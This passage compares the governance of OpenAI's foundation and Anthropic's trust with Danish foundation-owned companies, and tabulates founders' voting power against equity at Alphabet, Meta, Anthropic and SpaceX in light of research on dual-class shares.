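Foundation-owned companies are the nearest comparison for OpenAI and for Anthropic's trust. Danish foundations control several large businesses, including the drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Such companies perform about as well financially as others. Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Christa Børsting and Thomsen (2017) found that these companies had better reputations, paid their employees more and kept them longer.

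Low turnover among managers could mean patience or entrenchment. The companies' long survival suggests that low turnover did not ruin them, but these figures don't show whether foundations removed bad managers when they needed to.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied how such foundations supervise their companies. They found that companies performed better where there was more "managerial distance", meaning separation between the foundation's board and the company's managers and directors. One explanation is that directors judge a business more objectively when they do not also help run it. This finding counts against OpenAI's arrangement, in which nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board, which is closer to the model that worked better in Denmark. However, the finding is a correlation, and it concerns financial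 performance.

The Danish foundations also differ from both AI companies in what they own. They often hold a large part of the equity, so they lose money when the business does badly. The OpenAI Foundation has a 26% stake. Anthropic's trust has no financial interest, which removes the temptation to chase profit but also one reason to pay close attention. A government authority supervises the Danish foundations and the attorneys general supervise OpenAI's, but Anthropic's trust has no equivalent public supervisor.

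### Where the AI companies fall in these data

The founders' stakes and the companies' listing dates show where four AI companies fit within the research on dual-class shares. For Alphabet and Anthropic, the table assumes that each company's founders always vote together.

| Company | Founders' votes | Founders' equity | Votes divided by equity | Seventh year after listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
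| Alphabet | 52.7% | About 11% | 4.8 | 2011 |
| Meta | 60.8% | About 13.5% | 4.5 | 2019 |
| Anthropic | 61.3% | About 14% | 4.4 | 2033 |
| SpaceX | 82.3% | About 42% | 2.0 | 2033 |

SpaceX restricts its shareholders the most, but its ratio of votes to equity is close to the average of 2.2 in the main sample of Masulis and colleagues, because Elon Musk owns so much of the company. The other three companies are well above that average. If Anthropic's founders give away 80% of their equity as promised, they will also lose the votes attached to those shares, which will leave them with about 52.3% of the votes and 2.8% of the equity, a ratio of about 19. The research suggests that spending would then be careless, but it mostly covers founders who kept their wealth in the company or sold shares for their own benefit, and people who give their fortunes away may behave differently.

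Many years ago, Alphabet and Meta passed the age at which dual-class companies usually start to trade at a discount, and they have since become two of the most valuable companies in the world. An average across hundreds of companies, most far smaller, is a weak guide to any one of them. The incentive problem applies more readily to AI companies because it depends on the size of the controller's stake and not on the industry.
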